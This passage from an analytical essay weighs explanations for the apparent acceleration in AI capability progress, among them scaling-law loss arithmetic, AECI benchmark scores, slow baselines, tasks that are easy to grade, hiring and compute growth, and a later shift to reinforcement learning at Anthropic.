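L is the loss, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and A and α are constants. C is effective compute, the compute used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If, for illustration, E is 0.5 and α is 0.1, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 95 times as much effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a laboratory reaches that point in about two years. With α at 0.05, it takes about four. More than three and a half years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's publication of the data, so ordinary growth could produce a fall of this size without help from AI if it reached the base models all at once.

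If OpenAI has been catching up, the fall should soon slow, perhaps towards 0.04 a year, the average rate of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 over the whole period. If AI is now producing pretraining ideas at an increasing rate, the fall should stay steep or become steeper. A continued straight line would be more impressive than it looks because, under the formula, ordinary growth in compute brings smaller and smaller reductions as the loss approaches its floor.

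The measurements may also have flaws. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures are corrected for this. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. The next table shows pretraining losses and AECI scores for four OpenAI models. The figures are from Kaplan's post, as given in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

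| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

AECI rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, but the loss barely changed because the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but a lower AECI than o1 and o3. A laboratory's progress could therefore speed up greatly on one measure without speeding up on the other.

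### A slow baseline or a single jump

Any claim that progress has doubled depends on how fast it was in the earlier period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 would be 1.45 times as fast.

If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when Anthropic is compared with the rest of the industry, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. Todd describes the same pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, a large jump in ability in spring 2026. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly normal when compared with the industry trend, even though both comparisons started from the same AECI scores, as a reader of Todd's essay pointed out. A slow baseline probably explains part of the acceleration, but if METR's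 main interval begins at 1.5, few of its alternative estimates can have been as low as 1.1.

In spring, observers could also reasonably suspect that Mythos was a fluke or an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large. A one-off increase in size would be expected to produce a jump, followed by a return to the earlier rate of improvement.

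Later models don't fit that prediction well. thezvi writes that the public models alone could still support a single jump, but that the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's data quite well. On that reading, a larger model accounts for part of the 1.9, but most of the acceleration remains.

### Tests that favour checkable work

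Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, and laboratories can train directly on similar tasks. If this explains the acceleration, scores should have risen faster in maths and programming than in work that is hard to grade.

Epoch AI's April study found some support for this. It looked for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking which best predicted later models' results. ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests had all accelerated since 2023. The fourth, WeirdML, had not. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts at each and no outside tools.

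WeirdML's results can't settle the question. A program also grades WeirdML's tasks, so being easy to check is evidently not enough to produce an acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in slope reliably.

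This explanation also fits the slow growth of OpenAI's real-world task lengths, which Naam compared with benchmark forecasts. It doesn't fit OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning on graded tasks does not directly improve a base model's predictions of unseen text. Results on checkable tasks therefore probably exaggerate how much more useful models have become, but this can't account for every sign of faster progress.

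### More people and more experiments

Faster hiring could also speed up progress. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling research speed through hiring alone would take about 3.5 times as many equally good researchers, on top of the growth that sustained the earlier trend. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and still credited AI with most of the acceleration. At OpenAI, documented research effort grew most in safety and alignment between January and September, with working weeks up 77 per cent, so much of the company's extra human effort was not aimed at making models more capable.

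Growth in experiment compute is harder to rule out as an explanation, because METR's firm conclusion covers only training compute. If the supply of chips for experiments grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on all R&D compute, nearly fivefold in a year, research would be 2.06 times as fast after a year by Greenblatt's rule, compared with 1.64 times for Kwa's usual threefold growth. The extra growth would account for a speedup of about 1.26 times. Spending is only a rough guide to experiment compute, since it includes final training runs and running the agents themselves, but the extra growth could account for a sizeable part of a twofold acceleration.

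### A late shift to reinforcement learning

Among the rival explanations, the arrival of reasoning models fits the published data best. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as others, on top of an immediate jump in performance. They arrived in 2024, alongside more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, so Epoch AI can't separate the causes. Coding agents are an unlikely cause because they were too weak at the time.

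After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have gone through the same speedup as OpenAI, but later. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no break in their trend until late 2025, so each company sped up once, roughly twofold. The frontier is not moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be by now if coding agents had added a second twofold speedup across the industry.

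Kaplan's figures support the comparison. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or 24 points a year, not far below the recent rate of 29 for Anthropic's models. Claude went from 130 to 140 in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 15 points a year, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length. The timing fits if Anthropic substantially increased its reinforcement learning only later in 2025.

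This explanation is also consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered most at the start. The two differ about 2026. On nostalgebraist's account, the slope should change once and then stay constant, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep making the line steeper. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen further supports the AI explanation, but outsiders can't see how much. If the gains from reinforcement learning were fading just as agents became more useful, a growing contribution from AI could also hide the slowdown, and the published AECI scores would lie on a straight line under either explanation.
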